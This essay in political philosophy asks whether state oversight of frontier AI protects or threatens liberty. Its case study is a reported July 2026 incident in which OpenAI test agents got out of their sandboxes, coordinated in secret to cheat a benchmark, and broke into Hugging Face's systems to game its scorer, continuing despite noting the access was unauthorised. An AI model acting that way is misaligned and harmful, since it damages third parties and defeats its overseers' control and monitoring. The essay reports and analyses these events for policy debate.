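# Does strong state oversight of frontier AI protect or threaten freedom?

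## What freedom means here, and why a state might protect it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and, by extension, the few companies that build them. Governments have begun to claim powers over it. State oversight covers all such powers, from a duty to publish test results, through audits and licences, to bans on release and state ownership. Supporters usually defend these powers as protection against accidents, crime and war, but much of the dispute is about liberty. One camp holds that people are free only where a public authority stops others from harming or coercing them, and that powerful AI makes such an authority more necessary. The other camp fears the authority more than the models, because officials who can inspect, block or seize AI systems could use that power against critics, rivals and minorities.

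Both camps appeal to freedom, and they often mean different things by it.

### Three conceptions of freedom

The standard starting point is *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a lecture by the Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1958), which defined political liberty in its "negative" sense as the area within which a person can act unobstructed by others. Philosophers now call this freedom as non-interference. Only obstruction by other people counts, so being unable to jump ten feet into the air does not make a man unfree, and being too poor to buy bread does so only if other people's arrangements keep him poor. Berlin concluded that liberty in this sense depends on how much a government interferes and not on who governs. A lenient despot may therefore leave his subjects freer than a democracy that interferes more, a consequence many readers find odd.

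The second conception grew out of dissatisfaction with that result. Its best-known modern defender is the philosopher Philip Pettit, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003). Pettit understands freedom as non-domination, meaning that a person is free when nobody holds unchecked power over them, whether or not it is used. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. The slave is still unfree, because he depends on his master's favour and has to keep it. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) takes a three-part definition from Pettit, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices that the other is in a position to make. Removing any of these three parts reduces the domination.

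Some philosophers object that non-domination just means being reliably left alone. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* traces this objection to William Paley in 1785 and gives Pettit's answer that a master who reliably leaves people alone because he is exceptionally kind is still a master. Republicans want to reduce this domination, either by curbing the master's power or by making other people less dependent on him. In AI policy, the first suggests law and the second suggests rival suppliers.

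It is harder to say when power is arbitrary. On a procedural account, power is not arbitrary if effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably control it. On a democratic account, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or through representatives. An expert agency that faithfully applied published rules would meet the procedural standard, but not the democratic one if no voter or parliament could change those rules. Officials can have discretion under either account. The encyclopedia's example is the Federal Reserve, whose officials have wide latitude but are accountable for the goals Congress set them.

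The third conception, pluralist freedom, describes a society more than a person. It exists where many groups, firms and communities can live, speak and build by their own values, with no single body deciding for all. Berlin found part of this idea in John Stuart Mill, who feared that custom would crush variety and thought that truth emerges only where ideas compete. Berlin doubted the claim about truth, because strict Calvinist communities in Scotland and New England also bred a love of truth and fiery individualism. This counterexample weakens Mill's claim more than it weakens pluralism, because a pluralist society has room for strict communities.

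Writers on local and federal government make a stronger case for pluralism. They argue that authority should sit at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively, and that a community's self-government has value even when a higher body would do the job more efficiently. They also argue that many overlapping centres of decision allow experiment and leave a society with alternatives when one centre fails. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gathers these arguments to judge a hypothetical governing superintelligence, but they apply first to human authorities.

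An example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose two countries each require companies to get an agency's approval before releasing a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. In the first country, the statute contains no criteria and allows no appeal, but the agency is friendly and approves all forty applications within a week. In the second, the agency applies a published test, gives written reasons and can lose in court. It refuses ten of forty applications.

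Developers in the first country are freer in the sense of non-interference, because none of their applications was refused, while ten were refused in the second. (A hospital that one of those ten models would have helped criminals to attack may see the refusals differently.) Developers in the second country are freer in the sense of non-domination, because every developer in the first depends on an official's goodwill, and a sensible company there will think twice before it criticises the government. Pluralist freedom depends on who can apply in the first place, which neither comparison captures. Suppose that the testing needed for an application costs twenty million dollars in both countries. Then universities, small firms and the volunteers who publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can run or alter, never apply, and the approval rate doesn't reflect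 their absence. Berlin's remark about poverty applies to them because a statute created the cost, so human arrangements, and not mere incapacity, keep them out.

The encyclopedia's entry contains a good reason to keep more than one conception of freedom. It describes an imaginary community where known, non-arbitrary rules regulate life down to the smallest detail. Nobody there dominates anyone else, but people can choose almost nothing. Most people would not want to live there, so they must also place some value on non-interference. Republican theorists have not agreed on how much.

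### The enforcement argument

People have long argued that liberty depends on a public authority able to enforce rules. Supporters of this view disagree about a good deal, but the argument has four premises.

1. Other people can harm or coerce me, and when they do they take away my freedom.
2. I cannot reliably prevent this by my own strength or by private arrangement.
3. A public authority can prevent much of it, at a smaller cost in freedom than it saves.
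4. The law binds that authority too, so that it does not become the next coercer.

If all four hold, people are freer under such an authority than without one.

Berlin accepted that private parties can take away people's freedom, and illustrated this with the proverb "freedom for the pike is death for the minnows." On his reading, the classical English philosophers saw that unlimited freedom would let everyone interfere with everyone else, and that the strong would then suppress the liberties of the weak. Republican theorists go further and hold that a private party can take away freedom without interfering at all. Hamilton applies this view to technology companies. He argues that the owners of advertising and social media algorithms can influence what users do and think, and how elections go, while users have almost no means of holding them to account. But he is discussing recommendation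 systems, not frontier models, and users can close their accounts, whereas slaves could not leave their masters. How far his argument applies to frontier AI depends on how hard it becomes to do without a given company's model.

Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century author of *Leviathan*, is the classic source for the second premise. In Berlin's summary, Hobbes believed that people would destroy one another and turn social life into a jungle unless strong safeguards kept them in their places. John Locke, writing later in the century, was less grim about human nature but reached a similar conclusion. In *Second Treatise of Government*, he described life without government as free but "full of fears and continual dangers", because most people do not strictly observe justice and each must rely on himself to guard what he has. He added that without a common judge, people decide their own cases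 and misjudge them through passion or interest.

Immanuel Kant argued in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that people need a public judge even when they mean well. They disagree about who has wronged whom, and without such a judge each can only act on his own view of what is right, against others who hold theirs just as sincerely. This version of the argument applies most strongly to AI companies, because even a laboratory with excellent intentions acts as judge in its own case if it alone decides how much risk to impose on strangers.

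The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which draws on Kant's principle that force is consistent with freedom when it removes an obstacle to someone's freedom. Locke held that the purpose of law is to preserve and enlarge freedom, which he understood as not being subject to another person's arbitrary will. The most cited modern statement, Holmes and Sunstein's *The Cost of Rights* (1999), observes that all legally enforceable rights cost money, because taxes fund the courts, police and inspectors. This includes the rights to property, speech and religion that many people think of as freedom from government. The book concludes that a government does not violate freedom merely by taxing and spending, since freedom requires a government that does both. A reviewer in Times Higher Education (*Counting the cost of feeling free*) was surprised only that American readers were astonished,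 because Bentham and Mill had defended the same view in the early nineteenth century.

This premise needs two cautions. The first is that money spent on enforcing one right is not available for another, as Holmes and Sunstein themselves insist, so the existence of an AI agency proves little if it cannot afford engineers who understand the models. The second is Berlin's point that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom." He made it in a 1962 television interview, transcribed on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* page, after naming two adequate reasons for controlling people: human beings need other goods besides freedom, such as security or peace, and one person's excess of freedom deprives others of theirs.

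The enforcement argument uses only the second of Berlin's reasons. A rule that stops one person from coercing another can be defended as serving liberty, but defenders of a rule that makes the nation safer or richer should admit that they are trading some liberty for something else, even if the rule is excellent. Berlin, who had seen the great damage done by confusing the two, warned that rulers who coerce people in the name of their "real" selves, which supposedly want what the ruler wants, can call any oppression freedom. The enforcement argument avoids this problem as long as its supporters can identify an actual person whom the rule protects from another actual person.

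The tradition splits on the fourth premise. Hobbes rejected it, because his sovereign makes the civil law and stands above it. Locke mocked the idea that people would guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions. He thought a ruler who commands a hundred thousand men and answers to no law is a worse danger than a hundred thousand separate men with no ruler. He therefore required government by published standing laws rather than sudden decree, the same rule for rich and poor, and different people to make the laws and carry them out.

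Pettit also warns that the state is "a two-edged sword" which, without restraint, may threaten freedom more than anything it guards against. His list of the usual restraints is longer than Locke's: a constitution, elections that represent rival interests, limited terms of office, general and clear laws that bind the lawmakers, separated powers with independent courts, public reasons that opponents can challenge, and citizens who watch the government and object. All the other restraints depend on these citizens. So the fourth premise is true of only some authorities, and it can stop being true of them.

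### Libertarian objections

Libertarians share Locke's starting point that people in a state of nature may order their actions as they think fit, "without asking leave". Requiring official permission before anyone trains or releases a model reverses that presumption. But libertarians disagree among themselves about how much of the enforcement argument to reject.

Robert Nozick rejected the least of this argument. His *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends a minimal state, which only protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. He argues for it with a thought experiment in which people without a government hire private protection agencies. One agency comes to dominate each territory and in effect becomes a state, though nobody planned one. Nozick therefore grants the first three premises in a narrow form. He objects to a state that also redistributes wealth or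 imposes a pattern on society, because it uses some people for the purposes of others. On this view, a state could legitimately issue an order against a model that breaks into other people's computers, but not one about the opinions a model may express.

Nozick's less well-known treatment of risk applies more directly to AI regulation, much of which forbids conduct that might cause harm but usually will not. He allowed such bans only if the people they protect compensate the people they disadvantage. A follower of his could therefore accept a ban on releasing a dangerous model, provided the developer was compensated for any resulting disadvantage.

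In *The Cost of Rights*, Holmes and Sunstein name Nozick, Charles Murray and Richard Epstein among those who speak fondly of a "minimal" state while tacitly depending on a large one. They argue that a system that can really suppress force and fraud has been hard to build and maintain. This is a fair point about the size of the state, but it doesn't refute Nozick's view of its purpose, because a state may need a huge budget to do only what he permits.

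Libertarian reviewers criticized Holmes and Sunstein's argument. A review from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) compared their book to a speech in which Attorney General Janet Reno told federal officers that their government "has given its people more freedom" than any other in history. The reviewer found this idea alarming, because a right that a government gives does not seem inviolable. The two sides are partly addressing different questions. The enforcement argument needs only a claim about what makes a right enforceable, not about what makes it a right. The reviewer's worry is reasonable when officials confuse the two and begin to treat a liberty as theirs to withdraw because the government pays to protect it.

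Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that central planners cannot collect the knowledge an economy runs on in time, because it is scattered among millions of people who each know their own local circumstances. He thought prices convey the relevant parts of that knowledge better than planners can. A similar argument about AI would be that no agency can know in advance which uses of a general-purpose model will prove valuable or harmful, or which research direction will make models safer.

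Hayek thought liberty depended on well-constructed institutions that reconcile contending interests. Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) quotes a passage from *The Constitution of Liberty* in which Hayek rejects Jeremy Bentham's claim that every law is an evil because every law infringes liberty. Hayek wrote that Locke, Hume, Smith and Burke could not have argued this, and that they never made a complete case for laissez-faire. He objected instead to particular commands. People can plan around a general rule that they know in advance and that applies to everyone, but an order aimed at one person makes that person an instrument of someone else's plan. A published testing duty for all large developers could meet his standard, but a licence granted at an official's discretion could not.

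The argument from knowledge also has a weakness, which Hammond illustrates with economic history. Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso used the uneven spread of railways and telegraph lines to study the American federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905. They found that the bureaucracy grew as it became easier for politicians to monitor distant officials. The difficulty of monitoring had been one of the practical limits on the size of government. If the state stays small because it lacks knowledge, then a technology that provides that knowledge also removes the limit, and a liberty that depends on official ignorance needs some further protection.

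Murray Rothbard, an economist and anarchist, rejected the most of this argument. In a critique published by the Mises Institute, he argued that Berlin should have defined negative liberty as the absence of physical interference with a person's body and property. Under that definition, the first premise covers much less, because a company that refuses to serve someone or designs a persuasive product has coerced nobody. The third premise fails entirely, because the state collects taxes by threat of force and so commits the wrong it claims to prevent.

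The Mises Institute's *The Threats of AI Come from the State* applies this argument to AI. It accuses scientists who call for regulation of overlooking the "bad actor" with the worst record, the state, and repeats Rothbard's warning that the collective "we" in such appeals hides the difference between rulers and ruled. The article also concedes that AI could as easily strengthen society against the state as the state against society, depending on whether future tools are open, decentralised and encrypted. That is a stronger reason to prevent any single institution from controlling AI than to reject all public rules.

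Even under Rothbard's definition, many possible uses of frontier AI would violate freedom. An automated break-in to somebody's servers is an attack on property, and Rothbard would have wanted it stopped. He would have left the job to competing private defence firms and courts, which brings the dispute back to the second premise. Nozick thought that such firms would merge until one ruled. Hammond, a former anarchist, reached the same view for a different reason. He argued that small competing jurisdictions invite conquest, so they combine, sign treaties and end up looking like states again. Neither had a controlled test to support his view. Still, the burden of proof seems to fall on the anarchist here, because AI-assisted attacks cross borders in seconds and the private firms that would respond to them do not yet have an agreed way to settle disputes with one another.

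### The narrow corridor

Locke and Rothbard disagree about whether law can restrain a powerful state. To the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, the answer depends on the balance of power in a given society. They call the favourable range the narrow corridor, where state and society are each strong enough to check the other.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, describe what lies on either side of the corridor, using Hobbes's word Leviathan for the state. An absent Leviathan is too weak to keep order, provide basic services or protect anyone's rights, while a despotic Leviathan is strong enough to suppress society. They fear that advanced AI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. They give several reasons why the corridor is narrow. Officials and private groups both keep trying to increase their own power. The right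 balance depends on a country's history and economy, so one country cannot simply copy another's institutions. New technology also shifts the balance from outside, sometimes faster than institutions can adjust.

Hammond illustrates the corridor with two mountainous countries. Switzerland divides power among twenty-six cantons and regularly tops rankings of freedom. Afghanistan is also decentralised, in the sense that no government has managed to control it securely, and that weakness gave the Taliban an opening to impose order through repressive religious rule. Two countries cannot prove a theory, especially when they also differ in wealth, neighbours and wars, but the comparison does show that a weaker state does not always mean a freer people.

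The corridor changes how the fourth premise reads. Courts, newspapers, opposition parties, companies and voters need enough power of their own to make officials obey a constitution, and an AI policy that leaves every legal safeguard in place could still weaken the people and institutions that rely on those safeguards. The idea is limited as a guide to policy because it gives a government no way to measure how close it is to the corridor's edge, so despots and their opponents can both claim to be restoring the balance.

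### The instruments of oversight

Governments can oversee frontier AI through a range of instruments, listed below roughly in order of strength.

1. Disclosure duties oblige companies to publish safety plans, test results or descriptions of their models. Officials learn more but decide nothing about the model itself.
2. Incident reporting obliges companies to tell an agency about serious failures, often within a fixed number of days.
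3. Audits and inspections let outside examiners, private or public, check whether a company's claims are true.
4. Binding standards tell companies what precautions to take and punish those that do not. A company may go ahead without permission, at its own legal risk.
5. Monitoring of computing power (compute, for short) obliges chip sellers and data centres to report who is running large training jobs. This lets a state watch projects whose owners have told it nothing.
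6. Exclusion from public contracts uses the state's weight as a customer. For a company with few government clients this is a light sanction, and for a supplier to the military it can be ruinous.
7. Prior approval, usually through a licence, forbids training or release until an official agrees.
8. Bans and recall orders stop a particular model from appearing or take it off the market.
9. State ownership puts the models, or the companies that make them, directly under government control.

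Jawboning, which is informal pressure on a private party backed by an implied threat, has no fixed place on this ladder. A minister's phone call may be weaker than a disclosure rule or stronger than a ban, depending on what the listener thinks will happen next. Strength and domination are also different measures, because a licence that a court can review leaves a company less exposed to anyone's whim than a hint that no court will see.

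### Five questions for any measure

The philosophical dispute narrows down what a reader needs to find out about a particular power, but it does not settle whether that power is a good one. A reader can ask the same five questions about a statute, a decree, a lawsuit or a proposal.

1. Whose freedom does the measure protect, and from whom? The enforcement argument needs a real person on each side. Where the answer is national security or economic strength, the measure may still be justified, but on other grounds than liberty.

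2. What power does the state gain? The answer should cover what officials could do under the measure as well as what they have done so far, because an unused power can dominate.

3. What law limits that power? Locke and Hayek would both look for general rules, published in advance. Rost adds a test of scope: lower levels of authority must have shown that they cannot do the job, the power must be in proportion to that failure, and something must stop it from spreading.

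4. Who can contest its use? Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into three parts. People outside the institution can see what it does, some forum can make it justify itself, and somebody can impose consequences. A right to complain satisfies none of these unless a body with power of its own has to listen.

5. Do many independent developers and users remain? A measure can pass every legal test and still leave two or three companies standing, all of them easy for one government to supervise and hard for anyone else to do without.

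## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the case for public enforcement

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task in many steps and can use software tools. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack another company, and nobody there knew about the attack until about a week later. The case suits the argument for public enforcement because it is easy to identify both the injured party, Hugging Face, which had not consented to any test, and the responsible one, OpenAI, which had not contained its own systems.

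### What happened

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it wanted to estimate the limit of its models' abilities. It therefore ran them without the safeguards that stop its public models from doing such work, and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain the agents.

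The containment had been failing for two months. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) dates the first sign to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a message for other agents on an internal server. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet without permission. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who repaired the server when it failed in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing there. The repair happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed.

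By 8 July the agents had found a new way to leave one another messages. OpenAI later asked two outside groups to investigate the agents' conduct: METR, which measures AI models' abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports their finding that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents, each supposedly alone in its own sandbox, used the message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, did roughly 5%.

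The most common reason the agents gave in their reasoning text for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had first thought that they wanted the answers to the test, but METR and Redwood found that they already had a general method for producing answers. OpenAI added in August that its version of the scorer never made the check the agents were trying to defeat, so they gained nothing by the attack. Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some agents wrote that the access was probably unauthorised and then carried on, so a monitor reading their reasoning at the time could have found evidence of the attack.

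Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had also reported the matter to law enforcement. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led to an investigation, which found the culprits the next day, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July.

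The agents did little damage compared with the access they gained. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the finding that they reached only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with security tests. But they had obtained full control of at least one Hugging Face server and credentials to the company's messaging platform. They also used four accounts on four other services and took over part of a third party's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Hugging Face had to replace credentials, tighten its controls and bring in forensic specialists.

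Some of this account relies on statements by the companies involved. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but they agreed to a scope that excluded the extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned remedies. OpenAI also chose the dates they examined, although its agents continued to attack OpenAI's own network until 19 July.

### What public authorities did

No public authority intervened before or during the attack. Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026) reports that somebody had alerted the FBI well before OpenAI noticed anything. In Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, a company spokesperson said OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about its findings.

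The states were the first to act publicly. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a joint letter from fifteen states in August. The signatories told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack until it could show that it could do it responsibly. Alabama opened an investigation under its consumer protection laws on 24 August. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 10 September that the Republican senator Josh Hawley had begun a Senate inquiry. Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

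California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. He wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's conduct and make it give up the profits from practices he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

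The state also wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. California says OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had disclosed only 27 such incidents publicly. If a court counted 80 violations, one for each incident, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000. A court could count differently, but the order to change conduct probably matters more than the fine. None of these allegations has been tried yet, and losing control of an agent does not mean the agent successfully attacked anyone.

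By the five questions, this was a fairly mild use of state power. It protected identifiable parties, Hugging Face and its users, from another identifiable party. The attorneys general relied on existing laws, so they gained no new powers, although a judge who granted California's request would have a say in how OpenAI tests its models. Courts limit that power better than the law's wording does. No company could have learned from the words "unfair" and "nuisance" how isolated a sandbox has to be, and Hayek would have objected to that vagueness. But OpenAI can contest the claims before a judge. The suit also does not close the market to anyone else.

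The letter from the fifteen states is harder to classify. It resembles jawboning because its signatories have the power to sue and asked OpenAI to stop an activity without first obtaining a court order. But they made the demand openly, and OpenAI could have refused and left them to persuade a court.

### How well the enforcement argument fits

Intruders controlled parts of Hugging Face's property for about two and a half days. Even Rothbard would count that as a violation of freedom. No human chose the target, but Berlin's definition covers the attack too, because he counted obstacles created by other people's arrangements, and OpenAI had arranged the test. A republican theorist would add that Hugging Face was exposed to OpenAI's carelessness before July, because it depended on decisions about safeguards and isolation that it did not know about and could not challenge.

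Self-defence worked better than the second premise implies. Hugging Face found the intruders and shut them out without help from the state. TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI* reports that the company then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI tools, but the tools refused to process the code because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to review more than 17,000 actions. A rule that kept such models off the market would have denied Hugging Face a tool it needed.

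But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff, and even it could act only once the agents were inside. After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, searched its own test records and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Two of the three had not noticed, according to Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) in *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal analysis from the firm Ballard Spahr, so they had no chance to defend themselves.

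The case provides little evidence for or against the third premise, that a public authority can prevent much of the harm with a smaller loss of freedom. A duty to report serious incidents, like the one now in EU law, might have made OpenAI look harder at the events of May. But the people responsible for the response in July did not understand those events, and a company cannot report what its managers do not understand. A reporting rule would probably have needed to be combined with a duty to monitor agents or with an outside inspector.

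The events support Kant's point about a public judge more clearly. OpenAI decided how much risk to take with other people's computers and when it was safe to resume, and it later set the terms of the outside inquiry. METR has since called for independent investigations that also look for root causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists some of the questions METR would ask, including whether a particular training run had reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's remedies would work. Such investigations could take weeks or months, and companies can currently decline them.

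### Why stronger private actors might need more law

Samuel Hammond's essay for the Foundation for American Innovation gives a general reason to expect more cases like this. He reads Hobbes as making an argument about externalities, which are harms that one person's activity imposes on others without their agreement. The more technology enables each person or firm to do, the more they interfere with one another. Where these harms become large, Hammond expects either civil conflict or harsh enforcement.

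He uses the economist Ronald Coase to explain why people don't simply negotiate. In principle a factory could buy the right to pollute from everyone downwind, but finding and bargaining with them all would cost more than having a government tax the pollution. The problem is even worse for a developer whose agents might escape, since it would have to bargain with everyone who has a computer on the internet.

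Hammond thinks modern individual rights depended on governments with the money and staff to enforce them, an arrangement he ties to a particular stage of technology. He expects private companies to adopt AI faster than liberal governments, which are also held back by constitutional limits. Governments would then weaken relative to the societies they govern. Once they saw AI as a threat to their sovereignty, they would be tempted "to clamp down in a totalitarian fashion". He wants liberal states to adopt AI themselves and reform their institutions before that happens.

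The July attack supports part of Hammond's argument. People familiar with the matter told reporters that a talented human hacker would need a couple of weeks to do what the models did in hours. If that is right, the same number of careless or hostile people can now do more damage. But AI also helped Hugging Face defend itself, and Hammond's conclusion follows only if attackers gain more from the technology than defenders do. One intrusion is not enough evidence to settle that. The party that caused the harm was also a large corporation with a known address, which existing courts can reach far more easily than the scattered, AI-empowered individuals Hammond has in mind.

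Dean W. Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, offers a second defence of public enforcement. He describes himself as a classical liberal and opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", but in his Hyperdimensional essay *Before Leviathan Wakes* he makes an exception for catastrophic risks and gives four reasons for it.

1. Catastrophes are very bad, and a world with less large-scale death and destruction would be better.
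2. National defence is one of the main reasons for having a state at all, so a threat on that scale is the state's business.
3. Companies have weak incentives to prevent harms far larger than their own worth.
4. The state will get involved anyway, because a national-security agency will not ignore a technology that others could turn into a weapon.

Ball thinks the fourth reason may be the most important. He fears that officials who suddenly realise what frontier AI can do will try to keep it for themselves, which he calls "the ultimate dystopia to avoid". He therefore wants sceptics of state power to help define a narrow role for the state while they still can. He proposes placing private institutions between government and the laboratories.

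This fourth reason is a prediction about politics, so even someone who denied that the state had any right to intervene could accept it. Its weakness is that a narrow role may expand. An agency with a modest duty to prevent catastrophes acquires staff and technical knowledge, which a later government could use for something else. Ball would answer that such a government will come either way, and will do more damage if nobody has set limits on the state's role.

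The attack also doesn't fit neatly into the category of risk that Ball wants the state to manage. He defines catastrophic risks as extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing an advanced AI system, and he sets aside the idea that an AI might want to kill or enslave humanity. In July, no person misused the agents, and the agents did not want to harm humanity. They pursued a trivial goal by harmful means after their developer failed to contain them. If Ball's reasons for state management are good, they seem to apply to accidents of this kind too, provided the possible damage is large enough.

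### When the damage exceeds the firm's assets

Ball's third reason is that a model could cause more damage than its developer could pay for. Suppose Anthropic releases a model and somebody uses it for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball values the company at $800 billion, so even if every victim sued and won, together they could collect at most that amount and would bear the other $4.2 trillion themselves.

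To see how this affects a decision made in advance, suppose for illustration that the attack has a 1% chance of happening and that a $20 billion precaution would eliminate the risk.

| Who bears the cost | Expected cost without the precaution | Cost with the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 1% of $5 trillion = $50 billion | $20 billion |
| The firm | At most 1% of $800 billion = $8 billion | $20 billion |

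Society gains $30 billion from the precaution on average, while the company loses at least $12 billion by paying for it. A company that considered only its legal liability would skip the precaution, even if the courts worked perfectly.

This result does not depend on the chance of the attack being exactly 1%. The precaution is worth its price to society if the chance is above 0.4%, because $20 billion is 0.4% of $5 trillion. It is worth its price to the firm only if the chance is above 2.5%, because $20 billion is 2.5% of $800 billion. Between those figures, fear of lawsuits leads the firm to the wrong decision. The gap is wider for smaller firms. A developer worth $1 billion would have an expected liability of no more than $10 million for the same attack. This is a problem for anyone who wants many small developers and also wants liability to keep them careful.

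Real companies consider more than liability. Their executives may have consciences, and their owners lose future profits if the company fails, though a market valuation already includes most of those profits. But the $8 billion is a maximum, since some victims will never sue and others will fail to prove who harmed them.

The July attack doesn't illustrate this problem, because OpenAI could easily pay for what its agents did. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked for compensation in computing power. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* puts the demand at $100 million. Ball's figure for Anthropic's value is about 8,000 times that. The attack shows that containment can fail, but Ball's example is about what happens if a failure is enormous.

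Some libertarians draw a stronger conclusion from the same arithmetic. They compare a developer to a neighbour whose factory covers the street in lead dust. Most libertarians agree that he should pay for the harm, and many would say the same about imposing a risk of harm he could not afford to cover. If he keeps the profits when things go well but leaves others with the losses when they go badly, he has taken something from them without their consent. On this view, imposing an uninsured risk resembles theft, and stopping it requires no exception to libertarian principles. Nozick wanted society to compensate people it forbids to take risks, whereas this view has the risk-taker pay the people he endangers.

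Insurance is the obvious remedy, but it would be hard to provide for frontier AI. If each of a hundred firms has a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times its assets, and each puts a tenth of its assets into a common fund, the fund can pay for one accident, which is the expected number. If the accidents are independent, there is still about a 26% chance of two or more, so the fund needs reserves. The risk is harder to pool in frontier AI because there are only a few developers and they may fail in similar ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had incidents of this general kind within a short time. An insurer that promised to cover Ball's attack would need access to $5 trillion.

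Ordinary insurance would be useless for a disaster that left nobody alive to claim. The developer would have to pay the people at risk beforehand, much as an airline might owe a tiny sum to everyone whose house it flies over. In the example above, an advance charge of $50 billion would make the $20 billion precaution clearly worthwhile for the firm. But the firm would dispute the 1% estimate. If it persuaded everyone that the chance was 0.1%, the charge would fall to $5 billion and the precaution would again look too expensive, so somebody has to decide between the two estimates.

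Businesses could fill this role instead of a government by agreeing to trade only with developers that carry enough insurance and naming a private arbitrator to assess the risk. But they have made no such agreement, and a libertarian who thinks the danger is close may turn to the state because it already exists.

### Libertarian replies

Many libertarians would answer that the July attack shows no need for new regulation. Breaking into a computer is already a crime, and the United States has prosecuted it under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for decades. Schneier, a security expert, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under this law. He compared the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread out of control across university, government and military computers. That case led to a conviction, which an appeals court upheld in 1991.

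Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors could make a plausible case under a provision that covers anyone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. Switching off a capable model's safeguards while leaving it any connection to outside networks might count as reckless. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers. But the provision requires intentional access, and no court has decided whose intention counts when an AI system chooses the target. The comparison with Morris is limited, because he released his program onto a live network and OpenAI meant to keep its agents off one. British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether it should be an offence to release a harmful system negligently or recklessly.

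This reply rebuts the claim that AI developers operate in a lawless space. It is an objection to a specialised regulator that acts before any harm occurs, but not to the enforcement argument, because police, prosecutors and courts are a public authority. Nozick's minimal state would have all of them. The case leaves open whether a specialised regulator is needed until a court has ruled on the existing law.

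Tort law, which lets victims sue for compensation, looks like a weaker safeguard. The federal statute allows civil claims, but Delangue has chosen not to sue. He may have good reasons, and a private settlement that satisfies both sides would be a success by libertarian standards. But a company that can settle privately with its victim has less to fear from a public judgment, and other people whom its next test might harm have no say in the settlement. A victim must also know whom to sue. Hugging Face did not know until five days after its own announcement, and it found out only because OpenAI investigated itself and admitted its role.

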